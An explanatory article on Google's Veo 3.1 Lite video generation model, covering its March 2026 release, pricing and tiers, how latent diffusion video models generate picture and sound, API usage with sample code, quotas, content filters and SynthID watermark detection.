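# Veo 3.1 Lite: Google's low-cost video generation model of March 2026

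## What Google released, and the Veo models before it

Veo 3.1 Lite is a video generation model from Google, the cheapest in the Veo line when it was released. It turns a written description or a still image into a clip of four, six or eight seconds, with sound. Google released it in preview on March 31, 2026, to developers on the paid tier of the Gemini API and in Google AI Studio. The API lets other companies' programs use Google's AI models, and AI Studio is a website for trying them out.

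In *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, Google told developers of "high-volume video applications" that Lite would cost less than half as much as Veo 3.1 Fast, the next model up in the range, and generate video at the same speed. Developers could check the cost that day against Google's price list, where Lite started at five cents per second of video, but Google gave no timings to support the speed claim. Google also said it would cut Fast's price on April 7 and promised further news about video for developers.

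Press coverage linked the release to OpenAI's announcement the week before that it was closing its video app Sora. Li's report for the news site 9to5Google, *Google commits to video generation, announces Veo 3.1 Lite*, opened with the closure, and Android Authority's *Google introduces a new video generation model as OpenAI shutters Sora app* (2026) put it in the headline. People at Google invited the comparison. A launch-day post reproduced by TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI releases, begins "Video's here to stay".

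### A product for developers

A video generation model is a program that produces new footage rather than finding or editing existing footage. Its makers train it on a large collection of videos so that it can generate a clip from a prompt, the user's description of what should appear. Vercel, a web-hosting company that offers Veo 3.1 Lite to its customers, includes a sample request on its page *Veo 3.1 Lite Generate* with the prompt "A serene mountain lake at sunrise." From those six words, the model generates the shoreline, the light, the movement of the water and the sound. Lite can generate a clip from a description alone, called text-to-video, or from a description and a picture, called image-to-video. In image-to-video, the clip starts from the picture or follows it as a guide. For instance, a furniture shop could supply a photograph of a chair and ask for a slow turn around it.

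The model runs in Google's data centers, and developers reach it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends a request to another and gets a result back. A request for a clip contains the model's name, the prompt, any settings, and a key that identifies the account Google will bill. The sample code in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) does this in a handful of lines, one of which names the model. A developer who already used Fast could therefore try Lite by changing that name to "veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview", as long as the application didn't need 4K output or extension, which continues an existing clip with new footage. Lite lacks both features, according to Google's documentation page, *Veo 3.1 Lite Preview*.

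In a consumer app such as Gemini, Google's chat assistant, the person who wants a video types the prompt, and Google designs the interface, sets the limits and deals with the customer. With an API, another company does all of that, and its customers may never learn whose model made the clip. Google already offered Veo in many consumer products by March 2026. Li listed YouTube Shorts, Google Photos, Google Vids, the Gemini app and Flow, a filmmaking tool. ETCentric's *Google Veo 3.1 Advances Generative Video in Flow and Vertex* (2025) reported Google's count of more than 275 million videos made in Flow between its release in May 2025 and that October. Android Authority noted that Lite was not available in the Gemini app at launch, so most people who saw its clips would see them in another company's product.

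To use Lite through the paid tier, a developer needs an account with billing switched on. Google lets developers use some of its models free up to a limit, but it charged for Lite from the first clip.

"Preview" is a release stage in which Google may still change a model and sets tighter usage limits than for a stable release, which it calls "generally available". Google Cloud lets customers of its separate business platform use preview models in production and commercially, under special terms. The greater risk is that a preview model may not stay available for long. On September 30, 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), an independent log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded a shutdown date of October 22 for Lite and the previews of the two more expensive Veo 3.1 models on the Gemini API. Until then the documentation had given no date. Digital Matters' *Gemini Shutdown Dates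 This Fall* (2026) pointed out that Google describes its listed dates as the earliest possible ones, so October 22 was the first day on which requests to Lite might fail. Developers had just over three weeks to prepare. When Google retired Veo 2 and the stable versions of Veo 3 from the business platform, it gave customers about three months, from March 24 to June 30, 2026. By the autumn, Google had a newer line of video models for developers, Gemini Omni Flash, and Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced the latest of them on November 5.

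### What "high-volume" means

Google did not define "high-volume application". Vercel interprets it as an application that generates video continuously, whereas other customers want one finished piece at a time. A studio making an advertisement might generate forty clips and keep three, but its editor's wages would far exceed the cost of all forty, so a cheaper and slightly worse model would be a poor bargain. An application that makes a clip for every item in a shop, or every user who presses a button, has a bill that rises with its traffic and may have no editor, so the price per clip can determine whether the feature is affordable.

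Most examples of uses for Veo 3.1 Lite are suggestions by outsiders. The technology site Collab365, in *Google releases cheaper AI tool for generating short videos*, suggested apps that need dozens or hundreds of clips a day, such as automated social media posts and product demonstrations. It argued that earlier prices had kept developers of such apps on still images or manual editing. That is plausible, but Collab365 named no developer who had made that choice. Android Authority thought the clips were too short for anyone trying to make a film and more useful as animations for websites and app interfaces. Google's own post describes a demonstration app in which a user generates a clip, adjusts the request and generates another, so one person can produce many clips as drafts.

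Google named no customers for Lite in its announcement. The closest documented users are two companies that Fortin and colleagues mentioned in October 2025, both of which were using the more expensive Veo 3.1. Promise Studios, a film studio that works with generative AI, used it for storyboards and previsualization, the rough moving versions of scenes that a director prepares before production. Latitude was experimenting with it in software that turns users' stories into video. Latitude's plan looks much more like a high-volume application than Promise's use does, since every new story would need new clips. Both examples come from Google's own promotion of Veo 3.1, and neither includes the number of clips the company made.

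### From Veo 2 to Veo 3.1

Lite arrived a little under a year after Veo 2 reached the Gemini API. Google's *Release notes* for the API give the sequence.

| Date | Release on the Gemini API |
|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | Veo 2 |
| July 17, 2025 | Veo 3, which generates sound together with the picture |
| July 31, 2025 | Veo 3 Fast |
| September 9, 2025 | Stable release of Veo 3, with a price cut |
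| October 15, 2025 | Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast, in preview |
| January 13, 2026 | 4K output |
| March 31, 2026 | Veo 3.1 Lite, in preview |

The first Veo came before these models. *Generative AI on Vertex AI* (2026), the release notes for Google Cloud's business platform, still lists its preview versions among the models that customers had to stop using by April 2, 2026.

The largest step in the table is from Veo 2 to Veo 3, which generated sound together with the video. Veo 2 made silent clips, so a developer who wanted speech or traffic noise had to produce it separately and fit it to the picture. With Veo 3 Fast, released two weeks after Veo 3, Google began selling one generation of the model in tiers that differ in price and capabilities.

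Veo 3.1 kept Veo 3's price and added features, most of which gave developers more control beyond a single clip. Fortin and colleagues described three of them. Developers could supply up to three reference images of a character, object or scene, which helps keep a character's face the same from one shot to the next. They could also supply a first and a last frame, and the model would generate the video between them, with sound. Finally, they could extend an existing clip by having the model generate footage that continued from its final second, and repeat this to make a video of a minute or more. In January 2026, Google added 4K output at the top of the range.

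With Lite, Google instead removed extension and 4K, which was less than three months old, and lowered the price. The range now had three tiers: Veo 3.1 itself at the top, called Standard here to distinguish it from the others, then Fast, then Lite. Google Cloud's *Google models*, a catalogue for business customers, describes all three as "high quality", adding "low latency", meaning a short wait, for Fast and "low cost" for Lite. Those labels don't quite fit the launch post's claim that Lite is as quick as Fast. If that claim is right, speed is no reason to pay for Fast, and a developer would choose it for the extra features or for better-looking clips, if its clips do look better.

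Google had used the same approach for its language models a few weeks earlier. On March 3, 2026, it released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a text model, in preview on the business platform. It presented the model as its most cost-efficient Gemini model, for cost-conscious customers with high-volume traffic. Veo 3.1 Lite's name and sales pitch closely followed those of Flash-Lite.

### The enterprise release and the model card

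Lite reached Vertex AI, Google Cloud's enterprise platform, on April 2, two days after its release on the Gemini API. Google later renamed the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's release notes described Lite as a public preview and the most cost-efficient Veo model on the platform. The Gemini API and the enterprise platform are separate products, although Google sells the same model through both. Google Cloud says that the Gemini API is not a Google Cloud offering and has its own terms, and that a model may remain available there after the enterprise platform has retired it. The enterprise version of Lite also had a different identifier, and Google Cloud served it from a single region in the United States.

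The tiers were also at different release stages on the two services. Fast had been generally available on the enterprise platform since November 17, 2025, but the Gemini API still offered it under a preview name in September 2026. Lite remained a preview on both services for at least its first five months. Google Cloud's catalogue still listed it as a preview after adding Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, which became generally available at the end of August 2026.

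Google completed the launch on April 8, eight days after customers could start using the model, by publishing a model card, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026). A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the limits it knows of. This one contains little that is specific to Lite. It has the results of two quality comparisons with Fast, and one sentence reporting that Google's safety evaluations found no regression from Veo 3.1, with no description of the evaluations and no scores. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the architecture, training data, hardware and known limitations, because Lite is "based on Veo 3". It does not explain what it changed to make the model cheaper.

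## How a model like Veo makes video and sound, and what makes it expensive

Google based Lite on Veo 3, and its public explanation of how Lite works is the one it gave for Veo 3. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) covers the architecture in one paragraph, and the technical report on Veo 3, *Veo*, does so in one only slightly longer. Both describe latent diffusion, a method that starts with random noise in a compressed representation of a clip and removes the noise step by step until a picture and a soundtrack remain.

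Google gives no sizes or step counts for Veo. Alibaba and Lightricks do publish them for Wan and LTX-2, two open models that share Veo's general design. Those figures can illustrate the process, though Veo's own may differ.

### Encoding the prompt

A neural network works on numbers, so a text encoder, usually a language model or part of one, first turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. *Wan* (2025), the technical report by Alibaba's Wan team, describes an encoder that turns a prompt into a sequence of 512 such lists. For its LTX-2 model, Lightricks used Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that better text understanding made both the picture and the generated speech more accurate. Google does not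 name Veo's encoder.

The video network can use the encoded prompt only if it has learned which words go with which footage. Google trained Veo 3 on images, audio and video that several Gemini models had captioned at different levels of detail. The range of detail should help the model follow both a six-word prompt and a paragraph of directions.

In image-to-video, the supplied picture must also be converted. Wan's compression network can treat a still picture as a one-frame video, so the same network handles both pictures and video. Google does not explain how Veo feeds a supplied picture into the process.

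### Compressing the clip

An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames. At 720p, each frame has 1280 × 720 pixels, and each pixel has three color values, so the whole clip contains about 531 million numbers. Running a large network over all of them dozens of times would be very slow.

Diffusion models that worked directly on pixels used much of their computing on details too fine for people to notice. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) proposed compressing a still image into a smaller form, from which it could be restored with no visible difference, and running the diffusion on that form.

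An autoencoder does this with two networks trained together. The encoder shrinks the data and the decoder restores it, and training penalizes any difference between the original and the restored version. Researchers call the compressed numbers latents. Wan's autoencoder shrinks a video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in both height and width, but stores 16 numbers at each remaining position instead of the original three. This cuts the total by a factor of 48, from 531 million numbers to about 11 million.

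Veo 3 has one autoencoder for video and another for sound. Their encoders are used mostly in training, to compress real clips into latents. When a developer sends only a text prompt, there is no clip to compress, so generation starts with an array of random numbers with the same shape as a clip's latents.

### Removing the noise

The network learns to remove noise by practicing on clips to which the training program has added a known amount of it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that Google links to in its description of Veo, give the training objective as:

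L(θ) = E ‖ ε − ε_θ( √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε , t ) ‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- x₀ is the clean data, which in latent diffusion means the latents of a training clip.
- ε is random noise from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, with one value for every number in x₀.
- t is the noise level, which the training program picks at random between 1 and a maximum T.
- ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the clean data remains at level t. It is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest.
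- ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The network receives the noisy mixture inside the brackets, together with t.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise, added up over all the numbers.
- E is the average over many clips, noise samples and noise levels.
- L(θ) is the resulting error, which training reduces by adjusting θ.

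If ᾱₜ is 0.25, for example, the mixture is 0.5 times the clip plus about 0.87 times the noise. To predict the noise, the network has to separate it from the shapes and movements of real clips, which is how it learns what clips look like. In a text-to-video model, the network also receives the encoded prompt. Wan uses a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference between the clean data and the noise. Google does not say which variant Veo uses.

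Generation starts with an array of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the array, the program removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner result becomes the input to the next step. Removing all the noise at once works badly with an ordinary diffusion model, because pure noise is compatible with a huge number of clips and the network's best single prediction is close to their average, which looks like a blur.

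Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Better numerical methods have since cut this to tens, according to the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026). But the network often runs more than once per step. In a technique called guidance, the program runs it once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. Wan uses 50 steps with two runs each, or 100 runs per clip. LTX-2.3, a later version of LTX-2, uses three sorts of guidance and needs four runs at each of 30 steps, or 120 in all. Both counts come from *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* by Shaul, Liu and colleagues (2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Weizmann Institute.

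The denoising network in Veo is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model. In Wan, each token covers a small block of the video's latents, two positions high and two wide. In an operation called self-attention, the transformer compares every token with every other token and updates each one with information from the most relevant others. A patch of a face in the last second of a video can therefore use information from the same face in the first second. A similar operation, cross-attention, brings in information from the prompt. Google still lists consistency through complex scenes and complex motion as a known limitation of Veo 3.

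After the last step, the video decoder turns the finished latents into frames, and the audio decoder turns the others into sound.

### Generating sound with the picture

Google's *Veo* report on the previous model, Veo 2, describes the same design with video latents only. For Veo 3, Google added audio latents and applied diffusion to both jointly, so the model generates the sound and the picture over the same steps.

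HaCohen and colleagues argue that adding sound to a finished silent video loses information in both directions. A character's words determine how the lips should move, and the room on screen determines how the voice should echo. If the sound is generated after the video, the lips can't adapt to the speech.

LTX-2, one example of a joint model, has a video stream with 14 billion parameters and an audio stream with 5 billion. At every layer, each stream can draw on the other through cross-attention. The only positional information this cross-attention uses is a token's time in the clip, because a sound has to match a moment but has no location in the frame. The audio decoder produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and a final network converts it into a stereo waveform. Google has not said whether Veo 3 also has separate streams.

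Sound adds little to the length of the sequence because it needs far fewer tokens than the picture. In LTX-2, one audio token covers about 1/25 of a second, so eight seconds of sound need about 200 tokens.

### Counting the tokens

In Wan's training, the transformer accounted for more than 85% of the computing, and the text encoder and autoencoder accounted for most of the rest. The transformer runs many times to generate each clip, so the computing needed for a clip is roughly the number of runs multiplied by the computing per run. The computing per run depends on the size of the network and the number of tokens, which rises with the clip's length and resolution.

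Wan's compression ratio illustrates how many tokens a clip can require. The autoencoder reduces the 192 frames of an eight-second clip to 48 latent frames, not counting an extra first frame that Wan handles separately. After compression by 8 and grouping in twos in each direction, each token covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. A 720p frame is 80 blocks wide and 45 high, which gives 3,600 tokens per latent frame and 172,800 for the clip. A 1080p frame is 120 blocks wide and 67.5 high, which gives 8,100 tokens per latent frame and 388,800 for the clip, although a real model would pad or crop the half block.

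Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons is the square of the number of tokens.

| Clip at 24 frames per second | Tokens | Comparisons in one attention operation | Relative to 8 seconds at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, 720p | 86,400 | 7.5 billion | 0.25 |
| 6 seconds, 720p | 129,600 | 16.8 billion | 0.56 |
| 8 seconds, 720p | 172,800 | 29.9 billion | 1 |
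| 8 seconds, 1080p | 388,800 | 151.2 billion | 5.06 |

Going from 720p to 1080p multiplies the tokens by 2.25 and the attention comparisons by about 5. Doubling the video's length doubles the tokens and quadruples the comparisons. By the same arithmetic, 4K video has nine times as many tokens as 720p and needs 81 times as many comparisons.

Total computation rises less steeply than the last column, because a transformer also has layers that process each token separately, and their computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. *Wan* gives the transformer's computation as L(αbsh² + βbs²h), where L is the number of layers, b the number of clips processed together, s the number of tokens, h the width of the network, and α and β are constants. The first term covers the token-by-token layers and the second covers attention. The first term is larger for short sequences, but the second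 overtakes it as s grows, and at a million tokens attention can take up to 95% of Wan's training time. Under the illustrative ratio, a 1080p clip would take between 2.25 and 5 times as much computation as a 720p clip.

A model can avoid the steepest part of this curve. LTX-2 produces 1080p video by first generating a version of about half a megapixel, then enlarging its latents and refining them in overlapping tiles. No attention operation has to cover the whole clip at full resolution. Google has not said whether Veo generates 1080p directly or enlarges a smaller version, so the factor of 5 may not apply to it.

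Denoising video is slow on consumer hardware. In *TurboDiffusion*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 took 4,767 seconds, or 79 minutes, to denoise one five-second 720p clip on a single RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A data center can return the clip much sooner by splitting the job across many faster chips, but the amount of computation stays about the same.

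### Fewer steps

Cutting the number of steps offers the largest savings. An ordinary diffusion model produces poor clips if it takes only four big steps, because each step relies on a prediction that is accurate only for a small change. Step distillation trains a second network, the student, to reach in a few steps the result that the original model, the teacher, reaches in many. In an early version called progressive distillation, the student learns to reproduce two of the teacher's steps in one. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, and each round halves the number of steps.

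Shaul and colleagues trained their student to predict several of the teacher's steps in a single run. They tested the method on the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 with VBench, a benchmark that scores clips for visual quality and how well they match the prompt. They also generated five clips from each prompt and measured how much the clips differed. For comparison, they ran their own implementation of DMD2, an earlier method that trains the student to match the teacher's overall range of outputs without following its individual steps.

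| Version of Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) | Network runs per clip | VBench score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 83.90 | 0.126 |
| Parallel decoding, 200 training rounds | 4 | 84.92 | 0.079 |
| Parallel decoding, 3,000 training rounds | 4 | 84.69 | 0.085 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 84.40 | 0.057 |

With 25 times fewer runs, the VBench score went up slightly, but diversity fell by 37% with the shorter parallel-decoding training and by 55% with DMD2. Anyone who judged the students by VBench alone would miss this loss. It would hardly matter to a shop that needs one clip of each product, but a user who generates five drafts to get five different ideas would get drafts that resemble one another. Shaul and colleagues also found that the longer training produced more movement, even though its VBench score was lower.

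Distillation can also go on for too long. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using distillation to cut a model that animates talking people from 50 steps to eight. The developers stopped after 600 rounds of training because the clips began to look less realistic.

When a model also generates sound, the student has to preserve both the movement and the audio. Shaul and colleagues reduced LTX-2.3 from 120 runs to eight and, based on sample clips, judged the results as good as or better than those of Lightricks's own eight-step version. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) compared a new distillation method with a DMD-based one on MiniMax H3, a model with 33 billion parameters that generates video and sound together. The new method gave clearer audio, and the gap was especially large at four steps. A score for the picture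 alone would not measure this difference.

### Cheaper steps

The other methods reduce the cost of each run. The most obvious is a smaller network. Wan 2.1 also comes in a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the larger one. It needs only about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. In Shaul and colleagues' tests, the small version scored 83.77 on VBench before distillation, against 83.90 for the large one. The gap was wider on the part of the benchmark that measures how well a clip matches its prompt, at 79.22 against 81.24. A developer with simple prompts might accept that, though VBench scores may not reflect differences that a viewer would see at once.

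Engineers can also prune a large network, which means removing parts of it after training. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) combined pruning with step distillation in one training process, using networks of different sizes at different stages of denoising. It reports a 30-fold speed-up on the 14-billion-parameter Wan, with "satisfied visual quality".

Stronger compression reduces the number of tokens. If an autoencoder shrank each frame by 16 in height and width instead of 8, the 720p clip in the worked example would have 43,200 tokens, a quarter as many, and need a sixteenth of the attention comparisons. LTX-2 suggests how much time this can save. On one NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip, LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds per denoising step for 121 frames at 720p, while Wan 2.2 took 22.30 seconds. LTX-2 was 18 times as fast despite having more parameters and also producing sound, and HaCohen and colleagues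 attribute the speed to its compact latents. The comparison comes from Lightricks, LTX-2's developer, and measures only the time per step, not the quality of the clips.

Compression can remove fine detail that the decoder can't restore. *Seaweed-7B* (2025) acknowledges that autoencoders have trouble keeping quality at high compression ratios. For the same number of tokens, though, it found that compressing more in the autoencoder gave much better results than compressing less and then grouping more latents into each token. The Seaweed team noticed no visible flaws in 720p video even at the higher ratio.

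Sparse attention keeps all the tokens but skips most of the comparisons between them. This is possible because each token in a video model takes most of its information from a small share of the others, as *LoSA* (2026) explains. The hard part is working out which comparisons to skip without doing them all first. *Spark-H3* (2026) tested the method on an eight-step distilled version of MiniMax H3, generating 14.4-second clips. Computing only 10% of the attention blocks made the transformer 2.27 times as fast, and computing 20% made it 2.08 times as fast.

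A tenfold cut in attention gave such a small speed-up partly because the first two of the eight steps still used full attention. Even if attention were the only computation, that would limit the gain to about three times. With 10% of the attention kept, the clips scored 24.80 decibels for pixel similarity to the full-attention version, and with 20% they scored 26.48, where higher is closer. A clip can differ from the full-attention version and still look just as good. Three earlier sparse methods, run on the undistilled model, had similar pixel scores and nearly halved the time, yet their VBench scores were as high as the original's or within a few hundredths of a point.

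A program can also reuse intermediate results. The array changes only a little between neighboring steps, so some of the network's internal calculations give almost the same results, which the program can store instead of recalculating. This works best with many small steps. It works less well after distillation to four large steps, because neighboring steps then have less in common.

For this reason, a company that has already distilled its model has less to gain from sparse attention or reuse. *DFSAttn* (2026), which reuses its choice of which comparisons to skip from one step to the next, sped up a four-step distilled model by only 1.19 times.

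Together, the savings can still be large. Zhang and colleagues cut the 79-minute job to 24 seconds on the same card, about 200 times as fast. They used three steps instead of 100, skipped 90% of the attention, and stored the network's numbers in 8 bits each, which roughly halved its size. Using fewer steps accounts for a factor of about 33, leaving a factor of six for everything else. They say the quality is comparable to the original's and show frames from both versions side by side, but for consistently good results they recommend four steps and slightly denser attention than in the test. Their timings exclude text encoding and decoding, which take a larger share of the total time when denoising is this short.

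### What Google has not said about Lite

Google has not disclosed which of these methods Lite uses, if any. Google DeepMind gives no parameter, step or token counts for Lite, and the Veo 3 documents contain none either. Google reports in those documents that it trained Veo 3 on its own chips, called TPUs, but not how many TPUs it takes to generate a clip.

Step distillation is a reasonable guess at why Lite is cheaper, since *DFSAttn* notes that many production models use it or a close relative. But Google may well have already used it for Fast, in which case Lite's lower price would need another explanation, such as a smaller network. Leaving out 4K spares Google the most expensive requests, but it doesn't make a 720p clip cheaper to generate.

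Several designs would also fit Google's claim that Lite is as quick as Fast at less than half the price. Suppose Fast took eight chips one minute to make a clip, and Lite needed half as much computing. Google could run Lite on four chips, and a clip would take just as long but cost half as much to make. Or the two models could need the same computing, with Google accepting a smaller margin on Lite to attract developers.

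The price doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because a price is a commercial decision. Google charges for Lite by the second, so an eight-second clip costs twice as much as a four-second one at the same resolution, even though it needs four times as many attention comparisons in the worked example. Google also announced its cut to Fast's price a week ahead, and a company can schedule a price cut without changing the model.

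## What the API accepts, returns and refuses

Google documents in detail what developers can send to Lite and what it returns, but explains little about how the model works internally. Most of the rules are in Google's developer guide, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, which has a separate column for Lite.

### One request, from prompt to file

A request needs a model name and a prompt. Google limits the prompt to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, which is plenty for a single shot. The developer can add a picture for the clip to start from, and can set the length, the resolution and the aspect ratio (the shape of the frame). This Python program asks Lite for a four-second portrait clip:

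```python
from time import sleep
from google import genai

gemini = genai.Client()
settings = {"duration_seconds": 4, "resolution": "720p", "aspect_ratio": "9:16"}

job = gemini.models.generate_videos(
    model="veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview",
    config=settings,
    prompt="A potter shapes a clay bowl. The wheel hums softly.",
)

while not job.done:
    sleep(10)
    job = gemini.operations.get(job)

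bowl = job.response.generated_videos[0].video
gemini.files.download(file=bowl)
bowl.save("bowl.mp4")
```

The call to `generate_videos` starts a job on Google's servers and returns immediately, before the clip exists. It returns an "operation", a record that contains the job's identifier, and the code stores the operation as `job`. The loop above then polls, checking every ten seconds whether the job is done.

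Google says a Veo request takes from 11 seconds to six minutes, with the longest waits at peak hours. That range covers the whole Veo family, so it doesn't show whether Lite is as quick as Fast. Users won't wait six minutes on a frozen page, so an application has to save the identifier, let them do something else and fetch the clip later.

Once the job is done, the program downloads the clip as an MP4 file. Google deletes its own copy after two days, so any clip not downloaded by then is lost.

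The second sentence of the sample prompt is for the soundtrack. Lite always generates sound, and a prompt can describe effects and background noise or include dialogue in quotation marks. Google has evaluated prompts only in English and warns that results in other languages may vary. A developer can also send a seed, a number that controls the random part of the process, but Google says that reusing a seed makes results only slightly more repeatable and does not guarantee the same clip.

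### Lite, Fast and Standard compared

On the Gemini API, the three tiers accept and return the following:

| | Lite | Fast | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 4, 6 or 8 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p, 1080p | 720p, 1080p, 4K | 720p, 1080p, 4K |
| Length allowed above 720p | 8 seconds only | 8 seconds only | 8 seconds only |
| Aspect ratio | 16:9 or 9:16 | 16:9 or 9:16 | 16:9 or 9:16 |
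| Frame rate | 24 per second | 24 per second | 24 per second |
| Sound | Always on | Always on | Always on |
| Starting image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last frame | Yes, with a starting image | Yes, with a starting image | Yes, with a starting image |
| Reference images | Listed as unavailable | Up to three | Up to three |
| Extension | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clips per request | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who wants four seconds at 1080p has to generate eight, pay for eight and cut the clip.

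Lite still lets users supply a last frame as well as a first. This suits product clips, where a shop may want a box to start closed and finish open.

Google's guide is inconsistent about reference images. Its input table marks them as unavailable on Lite, but its entries for Lite's clip length and rules on depicting people both include conditions for using them. The table is probably right, since Google Cloud's specification mentions reference images only for Standard, but a developer who needs them for a recurring character should test this before choosing Lite.

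Lite cannot extend clips, which limits it to short pieces. Fast and Standard can add seven seconds to an existing Veo clip up to 20 times, for a maximum of 148 seconds at 720p. With Lite, a developer could send the last frame of one clip as the starting image of the next. But a still image contains no movement or sound, so a walking figure might change pace at the join, and a voice or music would probably break off. Google advertises "editing" on its page for Lite, although the model accepts only text and images.

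### How many clips a developer can make

Google limits how often each project can use each model, so extra API keys don't raise the limits. Customers can see the figures for each model only in their own AI Studio accounts.

Some customers have posted their daily limits. In *Tier 1 Quota AI Studio*, on Google's developer forum, Henry_Winchester wrote that he was using Lite to make a few short videos for a client. He had spent £40 on credits that month, but AI Studio stopped him after ten requests in a day. A reply confirmed that ten a day was the Veo limit in Tier 1, the first paid level. In *Veo 3.1 (lite + fast) 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED for 48h+*, another customer reported the same limit for Lite and Fast separately and complained that the allowance had not reset for two days.

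A limit of ten clips a day is too low for the "high-volume" use that Google promoted. A customer reaches Tier 2 after paying a total of $100 for Google Cloud services of any kind, provided three days have passed since the first payment. At Lite's starting price of five cents per second, ten eight-second clips cost $4, so a customer who bought nothing else would have to make ten a day for 25 days to spend $100. Tier 3 requires $1,000 and 30 days. Google also caps spending in any ten-minute period at $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in Tiers 2 and 3. In Tier 2, that would allow 500 eight-second clips at the starting price, if the project's request limit were high enough.

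### Differences on the enterprise platform

Google Cloud's enterprise platform offers the same three tiers under slightly different rules. Google Cloud's page *Veo 3.1* lists a maximum of four clips per prompt instead of one, which suits applications that show users several drafts. It lists 4K only for Standard, whereas the Gemini API also offers it on Fast. The quota for each model is 50 a minute, but the page labels this figure as both requests and tokens. If the unit is requests, a business customer could order up to 200 clips a minute from each model.

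The specification for Lite on this platform is also inconsistent, marking image input as unsupported but giving a maximum image size of 20 MB for image-to-video. Image input evidently works, because the sample request from GMI Cloud, which resells the enterprise version, includes both a starting image and a last frame. The sample also has a setting to turn sound on or off, whereas sound is always on in the Gemini API.

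Google Cloud promises to keep Standard and Fast available until at least May 4, 2027, but gives no such date for Lite. It also lists security controls for the two more expensive models, including encryption with the customer's own keys and a choice of where data is stored, but none for Lite. A bank or hospital that needs those controls would have to pay for Fast or Standard.

### What the filters block

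Google filters the prompt and any uploaded picture before generation, and blocks those that break its rules. It then filters the finished clip and separately checks it for memorization, meaning footage that the model has reproduced too closely from its training data. An audio filter or a fault in processing the sound can also block a clip. Google does not charge for blocked clips.

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes the enterprise platform's filters in more detail. They cover a dozen categories, including violence, hate, sexual content, dangerous content, child safety and material owned by third parties. An error message means a filter has blocked the input. If a customer asks for four clips and receives three, a filter has blocked the fourth after the model made it. A refusal may include a support code that identifies the category, so the developer can tell whether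 a prompt was refused for violence or for naming a film star.

Google Cloud rejects photorealistic clips of prominent people, and clips of children, unless it has approved the customer's project to generate them.

The Gemini API's `personGeneration` setting sets rules for depicting people, but Lite permits only one value for each type of input. The value is `allow_all`, which includes children, for text-to-video and `allow_adult` for image-to-video. The stricter rule for images makes sense because an uploaded photograph may show a real child, while a written description usually produces someone who doesn't exist. In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, Google permits only `allow_adult` for Veo 3 and 3.1, whatever the input. A children's publisher in Paris therefore could not use Lite to animate a story about a schoolgirl, even from text alone.

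### SynthID and what a detector can show

Every Veo clip contains SynthID, Google's watermark. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a signal that people can't perceive but that matching software can find, even after someone has cropped, compressed or filtered the file. In video, the signal is in both the picture and the sound. When a user uploads a clip to the Gemini app and asks about its origin, Google checks the two tracks separately and reports which segments contain the watermark. For example, the app could report that ten seconds of the voice came from Google's AI and that it found no watermark in the picture.

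On October 7, 2026, Google opened a website for such checks to the public. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, wrote that it covers content from Google's AI and partner companies' tools. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, counted four companies in all and noted that Google bars bulk queries. A journalist can therefore check a suspicious clip there, but a social network can't use the site to screen everything its users post.

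A positive result is evidence that a participating company's AI made or edited some of the file. It doesn't identify the person responsible, and it doesn't show whether the clip is misleading, since an advertisement and a hoax get the same watermark. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the clip may be camera footage or the output of one of the many generators outside the scheme.

Positive results can also be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that the detector labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, and because they were stills, they are weak evidence about video. A false positive can do damage in politics because it lets people dismiss a genuine picture as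 fake.

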